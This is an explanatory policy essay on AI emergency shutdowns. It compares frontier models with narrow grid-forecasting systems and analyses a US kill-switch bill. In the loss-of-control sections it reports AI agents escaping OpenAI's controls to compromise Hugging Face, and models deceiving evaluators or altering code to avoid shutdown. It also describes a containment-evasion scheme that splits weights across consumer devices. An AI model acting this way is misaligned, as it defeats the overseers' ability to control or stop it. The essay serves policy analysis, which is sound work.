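# Which AI an emergency shutdown targets: frontier general models or narrow machine learning in infrastructure

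## What would an emergency shutdown stop, and what kinds of AI are in question?

An emergency shutdown of artificial intelligence is a rapid, ordered stop of AI systems that are already running. It differs from a ban on building new systems and from a halt, which is a longer, planned stop to the development or use of a whole class of AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give two cases in which a government might want an emergency shutdown: an AI system has escaped its developer's control and is running in a data centre, or somebody is using an AI system for a large cyberattack. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned of human extinction from advanced AI.

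*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding duties about stopping AI in only seven. Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed new powers to shut AI down. Whoever uses such a power will have to specify which AI to stop, because the term covers both a chatbot that writes software and a program that predicts how much electricity a region will use tomorrow morning.

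### Four acts under one name

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" partly because it makes stopping sound like one decisive act that turns a machine off. With AI, the phrase can mean at least four things: stopping a model's training, stopping inference, cutting off users, and cutting power or network connections to the machines.

Training is the long computation that produces a model by adjusting a large set of stored numbers, the model weights, until the model's outputs fit the training data. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a single large project to build artificial general intelligence, calls for a way to stop a training run at very short notice. A member of the technical staff could request a pause and one designated contact could carry it out alone, but longer pauses would need more senior approval. Stopping a run does not affect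 finished models. Barnett and colleagues point out that if dangerous systems already exist, controls on training matter less and authorities have to turn to controlling inference.

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. To stop it completely, an authority has to reach every copy of the model, because anyone who holds the weights can run it. This is feasible when one company keeps the weights on its own machines, but much harder when the developer has published them, as with an open-weight model, and cannot switch off other people's copies.

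Cutting off access to a model is milder than shutting it down. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the steps a company that hosts models for others can take: slow down a customer's requests, suspend the customer, retire a version of the model, or close the platform. When one customer is suspended, everyone else can still use the model. The best-known order to cut access came in June 2026, when the US government told the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

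Cutting power or network connections to a site affects everything running there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes unplugging a whole data centre from unplugging particular chips or servers inside it, and warns that unplugging the whole centre does collateral harm if it also houses important non-AI computing. Barnett and colleagues are unsure that any shutdown would be feasible if a dangerous system had spread to large numbers of personal computers. The measures they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid.

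A single legal power can cover several of these acts. According to Anadolu Agency, the US bill would require companies to keep the ability to refuse new requests, restrict users, reduce a system's computing power, disable single capabilities or shut a model down altogether.

All four depend on assumptions stated in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026): people must spot the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. The last assumption is the one that concerns infrastructure. Perez's comparisons include a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was supposed to prevent.

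### Frontier models and narrow machine learning

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer trains it on text, program code and often images from a vast range of sources, and it can do unrelated jobs, such as answering a legal question or writing and running a program. Training takes an enormous amount of computing (the US bill sets its threshold at more than $100 million worth). The finished model usually runs across many machines in data centres, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* observes. Customers reach it over the internet.

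A narrow machine learning model is trained for one task or one kind of data. One example comes from ISO New England, which operates the power grid in the northeastern corner of the United States. Roberts (2026), in *Prototype Methodology for 7-Day Probabilistic Load Forecast*, describes models that predict electricity demand, or "load". Each model consists of 25 neural networks (webs of simple calculations with adjustable numbers), one for the day's total energy and one for each of the 24 hours. The models take little computing power to run, and one of Roberts's methods puts 150 weather scenarios through three of them, 450 runs in all, to show the uncertainty in a single forecast. The networks output only demand figures in megawatts and can't process language or code.

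The power industry uses "AI" for both frontier general models and narrow machine learning. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, treats AI as the umbrella term, machine learning as a method within it, and large language models as a specialised branch further down. Its list of machine-learning techniques starts with linear regression, which fits a straight line through data points. NYISO, the New York grid operator, forecasts demand with neural networks and linear regressions fitted by ordinary least squares, a technique from 1805. Under ERCOT's definitions, an order to stop "AI" would also cover those regressions.

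Large models are not always general. Some large machine-learning models, for example, work only on weather. A model like this is usually called a domain foundation model. It is trained on one broad kind of data, such as weather or proteins, and its users adapt it to many tasks within that field.

Conventional automation falls outside these categories. It follows rules written by an engineer to turn inputs into outputs, whereas in machine learning the training data determine those rules. The difference matters because a learned model can lose accuracy as conditions move away from those reflected in its training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, lists this drift among the risks of putting AI into operational technology, the computers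 and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. A controller, meaning software that directly sets a valve, pump or generator, can use either conventional automation or machine learning. So can an embedded system more generally, meaning one built into equipment or an operating process so that stopping it changes how the process runs.

### An ordinary day in a control room

A grid control room can contain all of these. The example here is a composite, modelled mostly on ISO New England, with the kind of assistant that California's grid operator has been trying out. The room has a demand forecaster on a local server, a weather model that a vendor runs in the cloud, a conventional controller, and a language-model assistant accessed over the internet.

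Under ISO New England's written procedure, *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), an analyst publishes hourly demand forecasts for the current day and the next six by 5.30 in the morning, and again by 9.30. Neural networks forecast demand for each hour of that week from recent demand and a weather index (an adjusted temperature in the heating months, a mix of temperature and humidity in summer). The analyst compares them with other models, gives each a weight, and sends the combined forecast to the energy management system, the software operators use to monitor and run the grid. Zheng's *AI in Grid Operations and Planning* (2025) reports that the company has used neural networks for demand forecasting for more than 20 years, with a target error of 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% in summer. AEMO's *AI in Power Systems* describes a September 2024 exchange among six grid operators from Australia,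 Europe and the United States, most of which were exploring machine learning for operational forecasts.

The analyst can switch this forecaster off without outside help, because the procedure allows giving every model a weight of zero and keeping the previous forecast. Another fallback is the older similar-day method, in which a program finds up to five past days with comparable weather and the analyst adjusts their demand curves to fit. Forecasters used to do that search by hand in books of historical demand, according to ISO New England's *One factor rises above the rest when accurately predicting future energy use*. But a fallback can perform worse than the system it replaces. Hydro-Québec put deep neural networks into production in October 2023. Verdict reports that during a heatwave the following May, the older of the company's two legacy models predicted a routine fall in demand that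 never came, and an operator had to step in.

New England's grid operator buys its weather forecasts from three private vendors. The vendors' models take in observations from weather stations and other instruments and predict conditions such as temperature, dew point and cloud cover for the cities that matter to the grid. Some models of this sort solve equations of atmospheric physics, while others, as EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative* explains, are AI models trained on decades of past data. A control room has little need to know which kind produced the forecasts it buys, so it may not be able to tell a government that asks. The analyst can stop using a forecast, but only the vendor or the cloud company that hosts it can switch the model off. The analyst would then use another vendor's forecast or the National Weather Service's, both of which the procedure already has the analyst consult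 when the vendors disagree. If every source were lost at once, the demand forecasting model would still run on its local server, but with outdated weather data.

The controller has the most direct hold on the physical grid. Automatic generation control, as engineers call it, raises and lowers the output of specially equipped power plants every four seconds, according to ISO New England's *Regulation Market*. It takes in the frequency of the grid and the flow of power to neighbouring areas, and works out a quantity called the area control error. In simplified form:

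ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Interchange is the net power leaving the area, and B is a negative constant, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that describes how strongly the area responds to a change in frequency. Suppose that B is −200, interchange is on schedule, and frequency has fallen from 60 to 59.98 hertz. The error is then −40 megawatts, so the area is producing 40 megawatts too little, and the controller signals the plants to make up the difference. Engineers estimate B from records, and PSC Consulting's *Automatic Generation Control* (2018) notes that most such systems need periodic tuning, so the rule also depends on data. But people wrote it, and anyone can check the calculation by hand. The grid operator's staff can disable the controller. The governors on individual generators then still respond to frequency,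 and operators instruct the plants manually. AEMO's *Automatic Generation Control, SCADA Dispatch Instructions, and Fast Start Facility Operational Behaviour* (2024), an Australian specification, includes examples for a disabled controller and for a lost communications link.

AI assistants for grid staff are a newer kind of system. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) of a tool called Genie, which helps staff check requests to take power lines and plants out of service for maintenance. Genie uses those requests, past records, operating procedures and questions typed in plain English to produce warnings of anomalies, lists of affected transmission paths and suggested next steps. Operators make the final decision. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management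 pilot* adds that Genie runs entirely in the data centres of its maker, Open Access Technology International, so the maker would have to shut it down, and CAISO could only stop using it. Engineers would then go back to cross-checking each request against internal systems and running simulations, which is slow and repetitive but familiar. The language model behind Genie may be much smaller than the leading ones, so a shutdown order aimed at frontier models might not cover it.

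If the government orders a shutdown of AI, the effect on the room depends on which of the four acts the government has in mind.

| Act ordered | Demand forecaster (local) | Weather model (cloud) | Controller (no learning) | Assistant (remote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Runs; may drift | Runs; may drift if learned | No change | Runs |
| Stop inference | Stops | Stops if learned | No change | Stops |
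| Cut users' access to hosted AI | Runs, perhaps without fresh weather | Feed ends if the order treats it as AI | No change | Stops for the control room |
| Cut power to outside data centres | Runs, perhaps without fresh weather | Stops, learned or not | No change | Stops |

Stopping training would change nothing in the control room that day, with one possible exception. New England's "fast" networks rely on the past two days of demand and weather, and if they do so through constant retraining, their forecasts would get worse quite soon. Stopping inference would shut down the demand forecaster and the assistant, but the weather model only if it is a learned one. Cutting access would leave the forecaster running, since nobody outside the building supplies it. Cutting power to the data centres would stop even a physics-based weather model, which no definition of AI would include. None of these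 measures would stop the controller, the only one of the four systems that moves physical equipment. Cutting power to the control centre itself would stop both the controller and the forecaster.

Whoever drafts the shutdown order has to decide which systems must stop to keep people safe. They then have to find out which other systems would also stop because they share a building, supplier or data source with those.

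## Does stopping a dangerous general model require stopping narrow systems too?

If a frontier model has escaped its developer's control, the obvious reason to leave a demand forecaster running is that a forecaster could never do the same. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition of loss of control from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that one or more general-purpose AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A demand forecaster is not general-purpose, so even very bad forecasts would not count as loss of control under this definition.

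Whether a shutdown can safely leave out narrow systems depends on what a system would need to escape and do harm, not on how the systems are defined.

### What loss of control requires

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worry most that frontier models could lead to AI permanently taking power from people. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can work out a model's goals from its weights or set those goals by hand. These models are getting better at pursuing a goal through long tasks, such as software projects. If they become able to do AI research, they could help produce a far more capable successor within months or a few years. That successor could take power if it had goals its makers never intended and enough ability to resist correction. Scher and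 colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%.

People dispute every step of this argument, but the steps show which abilities the danger depends on. New England's demand forecaster shares only the first feature, weights that are hard for a person to read. A wrong forecast can mislead an operator, but the system can't plan, write code, copy itself to another computer or improve its successor, because it outputs only figures in megawatts.

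In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes something close to a test for which systems to stop. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. As Barnett and colleagues summarise his plan, he would prevent the development of AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose all at once. He would also impose heavier legal liability for systems that have autonomy, generality and intelligence.

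The combination of autonomy, generality and high capability matters because many harmless systems have just one of the three. Automatic generation control adjusts power plants without human approval, so it is autonomous in a limited sense, but it only corrects one number. A weather model may forecast better than any person but have no other use. California's outage assistant, Genie, is more general than either because it works with written language, but it only advises the operators, who make the decisions. A system with all three properties could form a plan and carry it out across several fields without human approval.

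The test is hard to apply quickly because a model's autonomy depends partly on how people deploy it. If an engineer gave a language-model assistant the power to switch transmission lines, it would gain autonomy without any change to its weights. An official who had only a list of model names could not apply the test. Aguirre also wrote it for deciding what companies may build and who is liable for harm, which people can debate for months, unlike an emergency shutdown.

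Whether narrow systems need to stop too depends partly on whether the loss of control is adversarial or accidental. Gruetzemacher defines adversarial loss of control as an AI system working against the people trying to contain it. His accidental cases include automated systems that interact faster than people can supervise, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. He limits his definition to general-purpose AI, but this kind of accident doesn't require a highly capable system, and a set of narrow ones might cause it. He proposes a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off that separates the systems and resets quickly. At the national level, he would add legal authority to order AI systems shut down across whole sectors. Such an order could properly cover narrow models, but only if they were part of the malfunction.

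Some researchers doubt that loss of control will be a sudden escape. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili describes it as a gradual erosion of human oversight that has already begun. But her examples are models that deceive their evaluators or modify code to avoid shutdown in research settings, and narrow forecasting systems can do neither.

### What advocates of a halt would stop

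Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would spare most narrow systems, even though few organisations want stricter limits on AI than MIRI does. In its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), MIRI still calls for a global halt to frontier AI development. The newsletter also quotes a statement in which Anthropic supports having the option to slow or pause that development.

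The fullest account of the plan is Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda of about 400 questions. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI worldwide. It could have levels, so that a government could stop some activities but not others. A halt might begin with an emergency response, continue as a pause of months or years, and become a moratorium lasting decades if necessary. During the moratorium, people could still apply narrow AI to problems in biology and medicine, and the range of permitted uses would grow as researchers came to understand AI better. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) makes the same allowance. Barnett and colleagues also expect many of the benefits of narrow AI to survive the restrictions they describe in their technical paper.

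Narrow systems do not get a blanket exemption. Barnett and Scher list how to identify systems that pose minimal risk as an open question. They suggest looking at narrow applications and at safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe. An operator might therefore have to show that its forecasting system is harmless before relying on the allowance.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sorts models by training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and treats them as follows.

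| Computing used | Treatment under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the agreement's technical body grants a carve-out |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a finished model | Banned |

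Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10²² FLOP and nearly two years to reach 10²⁴. The ban begins below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They set the threshold low because better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires. They say they would rather limit capabilities directly if anyone could predict them.

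New England's 25 small networks almost certainly fall in the top row of the table. A large model for weather or self-driving cars might not, but the draft agreement allows for such cases. Its technical body could approve carve-outs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that the body's director-general considers safe, though the United States or China could veto them. Research on specific applications would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. The examples include drug discovery, climate modelling and industrial automation, the last of which is the closest to running a power grid.

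The draft's definition of AI is much broader than its thresholds. It covers systems that perform tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which would include demand-forecasting software. Scher and colleagues concede that this may be too broad and say the definition should exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheck and image recognition. They hesitate to narrow it to machine learning because developers might then pursue superintelligence by other methods.

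The draft's larger limitation as a guide to an emergency order is that it would stop new training but let people keep using existing AI services, including ChatGPT. An emergency shutdown has to stop a model that is already running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that controlling inference would require more invasive measures than theirs. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP might help an official list the models that could be responsible, but it can't identify which one is behaving dangerously.

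The draft would stop narrow systems too if inspectors could not verify what their chips were doing. Owners of more than 16 H100s' worth of linked chips would have to keep them in declared facilities and power them off if this verification failed. The rule would not cover a forecaster on a small local server, but it might cover a vendor's weather model in the cloud. Barnett and colleagues' "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, in which governments act only after serious harm, could also stop narrow systems. After dealing with the immediate emergency, governments would either shut AI chips off completely or permit workloads they could verify. Narrow systems would be more likely to keep running under the second option.

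### Narrow models that are dangerous in themselves

Biology is the hardest case for exempting all narrow AI. A model that predicts which molecules will poison human cells could help chemists avoid them when designing drugs, but someone malicious could use the same predictions to look for poisons. The model would need no autonomy or general ability, since the user would supply the purpose and do the rest of the work. It would easily pass Aguirre's test and might still contribute to a catastrophe.

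MIRI's researchers count novel biological weapons among the gravest misuses of AI, yet their standard example of what narrow AI could keep doing during a moratorium is work in biology and medicine. Both positions can be right, since one model may help design a vaccine and another a pathogen, but then knowing that a system is narrow isn't enough to decide whether to stop it.

The draft agreement would partly address this problem. The developer of a biology model trained with more than 10²² FLOP would have to show inspectors the code and data, and the inspectors could refuse permission. Nobody would check models below that level. Scher and colleagues observe that AI trained with around 10²² FLOP has so far seemed harmless. That is reasonable evidence about general models, which spread their training over many subjects, but weaker evidence about a specialised model, whose developer may have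 used all the training compute on toxins or viruses.

Still, the argument supports stopping particular models because of what they can do, and it gives no reason to stop a load forecaster. An emergency shutdown may also be a poor way to prevent an attack. If the developer has published the weights, an order will not retrieve the copies. The would-be attacker must also make the molecule or organism, which gives governments other places to intervene. Barnett and Scher mention pathogen screening among the defences worth preparing.

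### Tampering with narrow systems

A hostile general model might do its damage through a narrow system. For example, it could break into a grid operator's network on a hot afternoon and alter the forecasting system's weights or inputs, lowering the evening demand forecast by 2,000 megawatts. The operator might then schedule too few power plants and cause a shortage, even though the forecasting system itself had no hostile purpose.

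Gruetzemacher grades hostile systems by their strategic ability and by how deeply they have embedded themselves in critical infrastructure. He also describes how one might survive containment. It could split its weights into pieces, hide them on many consumer devices and leave behind a small program that monitors news reports and reassembles the model when they suggest that governments are relaxing their controls. On this account, a machine that appears inactive might still hold part of the model.

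But an intruder can tamper with conventional software too. One that can change a forecast can probably also send false frequency readings to automatic generation control, which uses no machine learning but controls power plants more directly. Officials would do better to shut down whatever systems the intruder has compromised, AI or not, because stopping every narrow model and no conventional software would switch off some systems it had never reached and leave some compromised ones running.

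There is a case for cutting connections and inspecting machines. Gruetzemacher's mildest class of response to a hostile system includes closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems. Only his most severe class extends to shutting down power and production. After an incident, he recommends that all systems restart in a limited "safe mode" for diagnosis until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. In New England's forecasting routine, the analyst already makes a modest check of this kind by comparing several models before sending a forecast on. A fall of 2,000 megawatts in one model ought to stand out, though a fall of 200 might pass for an ordinary bad forecast.

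Disconnecting the forecaster cuts it off from fresh weather data. Isolation also depends on defences built beforehand. Barnett and colleagues want circuit breakers in power grids, stock markets and supply chains, so that one failure does not bring down the rest. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American critical infrastructure even from a future superintelligence. As the essay's title acknowledges, such hardening is difficult, which is a reason for caution about relying on it today.

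Stopping all AI could even help a rogue model, because some of the systems that guard against one are AI themselves. Axios reports that OpenAI's new emergency procedures include an AI "security guard" that monitors other AI, and an order to stop all AI would switch it off too. Michael Vermeer, a RAND researcher whose proposals Gruetzemacher discusses, has suggested other tools, such as a program that would find and delete a rogue model. These remain hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher thinks such a program might have to be as unconstrained as the model it pursued, which would make it a concern too.

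### When nobody knows which model is responsible

In the first hours of an emergency, officials may have evidence of an attack without knowing what is behind it. Gruetzemacher's scheme does not assume an identifiable AI system running on identifiable equipment, and he writes that indiscriminate disruption of infrastructure may be necessary, and perhaps likely. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue system through its internet address, but warn that finding it could be effectively impossible if many copies were running on personal computers. Officials have begun to rehearse for something similar. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

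Identifying the model behind an attack can take days. In July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For a week after the attack ended, an official who wanted to stop the model might not have known which company to call.

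Waiting for an answer could be dangerous. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has become independent but has not yet spread, so it still relies on computers that somebody could find and switch off. Once it has set up copies elsewhere, containing it becomes much harder. If a broad stop would work during that period and a precise one would come too late, there is a strong case for the broad stop.

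How broad a shutdown order should be depends on what officials don't know. If they don't know which model is responsible for an attack, they have to consider every model capable of it. Several general-purpose models might be able to find software flaws and write code to exploit them, but neural networks that only output figures in megawatts can't. Not knowing which model is responsible therefore justifies stopping several companies' frontier models at once, but not the narrow systems used in the grid.

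If officials don't know where copies of the dangerous model are running, they have to stop whole machines. Closing a forecasting program would not stop a rogue copy hidden on the same server, so they would have to disconnect or power off the server, along with any ordinary software on it. A small forecasting server is poorly suited to running a frontier model, which usually needs many powerful chips, but the scheme of scattering weights across consumer devices shows why officials can't rule out small machines entirely. This uncertainty supports interrupting large-scale computing, starting with the places where a frontier model could actually run.

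A shutdown order could last much longer than a few hours. Gruetzemacher advises keeping every measure against a hostile system in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone, because relaxing early would return everyone to the starting point. Verification might take weeks. An operator that could manage one evening without its forecasting system might find a month much harder.

### What the grid loses

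Hydro-Québec's missed forecast in the May 2024 heatwave gives some idea of the loss from shutting down newer forecasting models, because the forecast came from one of the company's older models, the sort it would fall back on after a shutdown. A single episode can't establish the average loss, but errors in demand forecasts matter most in hot weather.

On a day when demand is 20,000 megawatts, New England's summer target of 2.6% allows a forecast error of 520 megawatts. If the fallback had an error of 4%, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would be off by 800 megawatts. Operators would have to find another 280 megawatts at short notice, roughly the output of a mid-sized gas plant. They could usually do so by holding more plants in reserve, which would cost more. A national shutdown order would make every operator do this on the same day, possibly during a cyberattack and without their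 usual weather forecasts.

Supporters of a wider order can reply that none of this weighs much against extinction. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is genuine, *d* the further reduction in the risk of catastrophe from stopping narrow systems as well, *L* the loss in a catastrophe, and *C* the cost of stopping them. The wider order is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

When *L* is the death of everyone, even a tiny *d* satisfies this condition, so the electricity bill alone does not settle the matter. The disagreement is about *d*. If a forecaster plays no part in the danger, *d* is zero, however large *L* is. If the order also switches off the AI monitors used to find the rogue model, *d* may be negative.

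The harm a shutdown would cause can also affect whether anybody orders it. Barnett and Scher note that an off switch used too late is useless and that false alarms could be damaging, but they do not say how to balance the two risks. Every narrow system on the list makes a false alarm more damaging, which gives officials another reason to wait. Gruetzemacher expects them to authorise drastic steps more readily if they know the harm will be manageable. Good fallbacks and a shorter list both help limit that harm. An order that spares forecasting systems may therefore be safer than a wider one, because a government is more likely to issue it in time.

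### When a wider order would be justified

To stop a dangerous narrow model, officials would need to name it, show that it gives users real help, not easily available elsewhere, in causing mass harm, and be able to reach its copies. A biology model on one company's servers might meet these conditions, but not if its weights had been published, because officials could not then reach all the copies.

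Tampering could justify stopping a forecasting or control system if there were good reason to think an intruder had reached its operator's network, and if isolating the system would take too long or leave a corrupted system in charge. The operator would also need a fallback that the intruder had not reached. Otherwise, it would be left with another suspect forecast or none at all. The same conditions apply to conventional software.

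Not knowing the source justifies a broad stop only until the source is found, and only if the rogue model is still running mainly on machines the order can reach. Once it has spread to large numbers of personal computers, stopping every known AI service would not remove it. Besides cutting power to parts of the grid, Barnett and colleagues list two other last resorts for further research: electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area, and pervasive cyber weapons. All three would affect narrow systems, even exempt ones.

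## Which AI would the proposed US and British shutdown powers reach?

Legislators in Washington and London drafted AI shutdown powers in 2026. The American bill applies to systems based on how much computing went into them and how much money their suppliers earn from them, while the British amendment applies based on where a system runs and who uses it. Neither tests whether a system is general-purpose or narrow, so each could stop some narrow systems and leave some frontier models running.

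### Cost and revenue in the American bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes it as a requirement on developers of the most powerful AI systems. Under the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict its AI or shut it down. The Secretary would act through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

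The sponsors took their definition of AI from a 2020 statute. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, which includes New England's demand forecaster. But the forecaster is not a "covered technology", a narrower term for AI systems whose development used computing that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. The forecaster is a set of 25 small neural networks, and the computing used to develop them would cost far less.

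The threshold is a dollar amount, so the amount of computing it represents will change with the price of computing. Suppose a company used 50 million hours of rented chip time to develop a model. At $2.50 an hour, the computing would cost $125 million and the model would count. At $1.90 an hour, the same computing would cost $95 million and the model might not count, though it would be just as capable. The text leaves unclear whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price, and whether to include failed trial runs in the total.

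The cost threshold could also cover narrow models. A model that only drives lorries would be covered technology if a company spent more than $100 million on computing to build it. Lieu may well want such models covered. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), he told the BBC that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, and one of his examples was "controlling transportation systems". But a small machine-learning model that sets traffic signals also controls a transportation system, and it would fall far below the threshold.

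An order can only go to a "covered entity", which is a company that meets three conditions. It must operate covered technology or a system that incorporates it. It must offer that technology to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Anyone who operates or supplies the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

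A utility whose engineers use an outage assistant built on a frontier model arguably passes the first test, because it operates a system that incorporates the model. It fails the second test as long as only its own staff use the assistant. If it also used the model in a chatbot for customers, it might pass the second test. Only the revenue test would then exclude it, because a utility earns its billions from electricity rather than AI.

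Several companies could qualify for a single model. A cloud provider that hosts another firm's model also operates it and sells access to it, and the largest providers might well earn $500 million a year this way. An order to the developer would not necessarily bind the cloud provider, so stopping a widely resold model could take more than one order.

The bill has a larger gap for the most advanced models. An unreleased model seems to fall outside the bill, because it is not on offer to anybody and has earned nothing. A newly released model might also fall outside it for a while if "such technology" means that particular model, because it had no revenue the year before. A court could read the phrase more broadly and treat a company's successive models as one technology. If it did not, the bill would apply least clearly to the newest models, which are the most likely to have dangerous abilities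 that nobody has seen before.

The Secretary could fix this by rule. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered technology and covered entity, so the $100 million and $500 million figures could change. Each time, the Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the technology can do, how companies deploy it and how they make the weights available. The Secretary would also have to consider the need to cover entities whose work could advance AI capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical or biological weapons. That last factor could bring in a specialised biology model, the kind hardest to exempt, even if it cost far less than $100 million to develop.

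The same power could also extend the bill to systems that are less useful to cover. The text sets no minimum size and doesn't exclude narrow systems in infrastructure. A future Secretary could lower the threshold until the bill covered large weather models. The revenue test would still exempt most of their suppliers, but the Secretary could change that test too.

### Which incidents would allow an order

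Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, there are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
- the technology does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
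- the technology conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

An AI system that escaped its developer's control would clearly count. If someone used an AI system for a large cyberattack, the system would be pursuing a goal that its user intended but its developer did not. The fourth definition, read literally, covers this case because it mentions only the developer and the operator, not the user. But that reading would also count almost any misuse of a frontier model as a loss of control.

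A loss-of-control scenario need not involve any damage. One of the bill's examples is a system that acts against its developer's or operator's instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure. For example, a grid operator might tell its AI assistant only to draft messages to power plants, and the assistant might start sending them. If the assistant was pursuing a goal of its own rather than misreading the instruction, the Secretary could order the developer to stop the model for every customer in the country. Putting frontier models into infrastructure would therefore create more occasions for an order and make each order more disruptive.

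All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exclusion makes sense, because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) discusses this wording alongside the attack on Hugging Face in July, which began inside an OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI could have argued that the most alarming AI incident of the year was not covered. A reasonable counterargument is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left once they broke into another company's systems. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown order would have a strong incentive to rely on that phrase.

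The awkward fit may come from the order of events. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. The incident therefore can't have shaped that draft, although Nairametrics calls the bill a direct response to recent incidents, above all OpenAI's admission. The incident probably did help the sponsors win attention for the bill.

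### What a utility would lose under an American order

If the Secretary orders a developer to stop inference on a frontier model, a utility's outage assistant that depends on that model would also stop, even though the utility is not a covered entity. The developer would have to tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, but only "to the extent practicable" and not necessarily in advance.

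The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and a failure to respond would count as a refusal, so this first stage of review could take up to a week. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill gives the utility no right to petition, and its emergency clause sets no expiry date for an order.

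The proposal addresses infrastructure, but in a different subsection from the emergency power. Under subsection (b), the Secretary would write rules on what companies must be able to do. In writing them, the Secretary would have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of responses, including moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Subsection (c), which contains the emergency power, calls only for action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It does not mention the harm an order could cause to people who depend on the model.

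Subsection (c) would not stop a Secretary from ordering a move to an earlier version. But a developer can obey such an order at short notice only if it has kept the earlier version ready. The rules under subsection (b) determine whether it must, and the Secretary has to consider including that requirement but may decide against it. An earlier version could also share the fault that caused the emergency. Nor can a developer switch on the utility's own backup, such as having engineers check each outage request by hand.

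The penalties would push developers to cut off more customers than necessary. A company that defies an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. To keep a few hundred utilities connected while cutting off everyone else, a developer would need a reliable list of which customers were utilities. Without one, it would be safer cutting off everybody, as Anthropic did in June when it could not sort its users by nationality.

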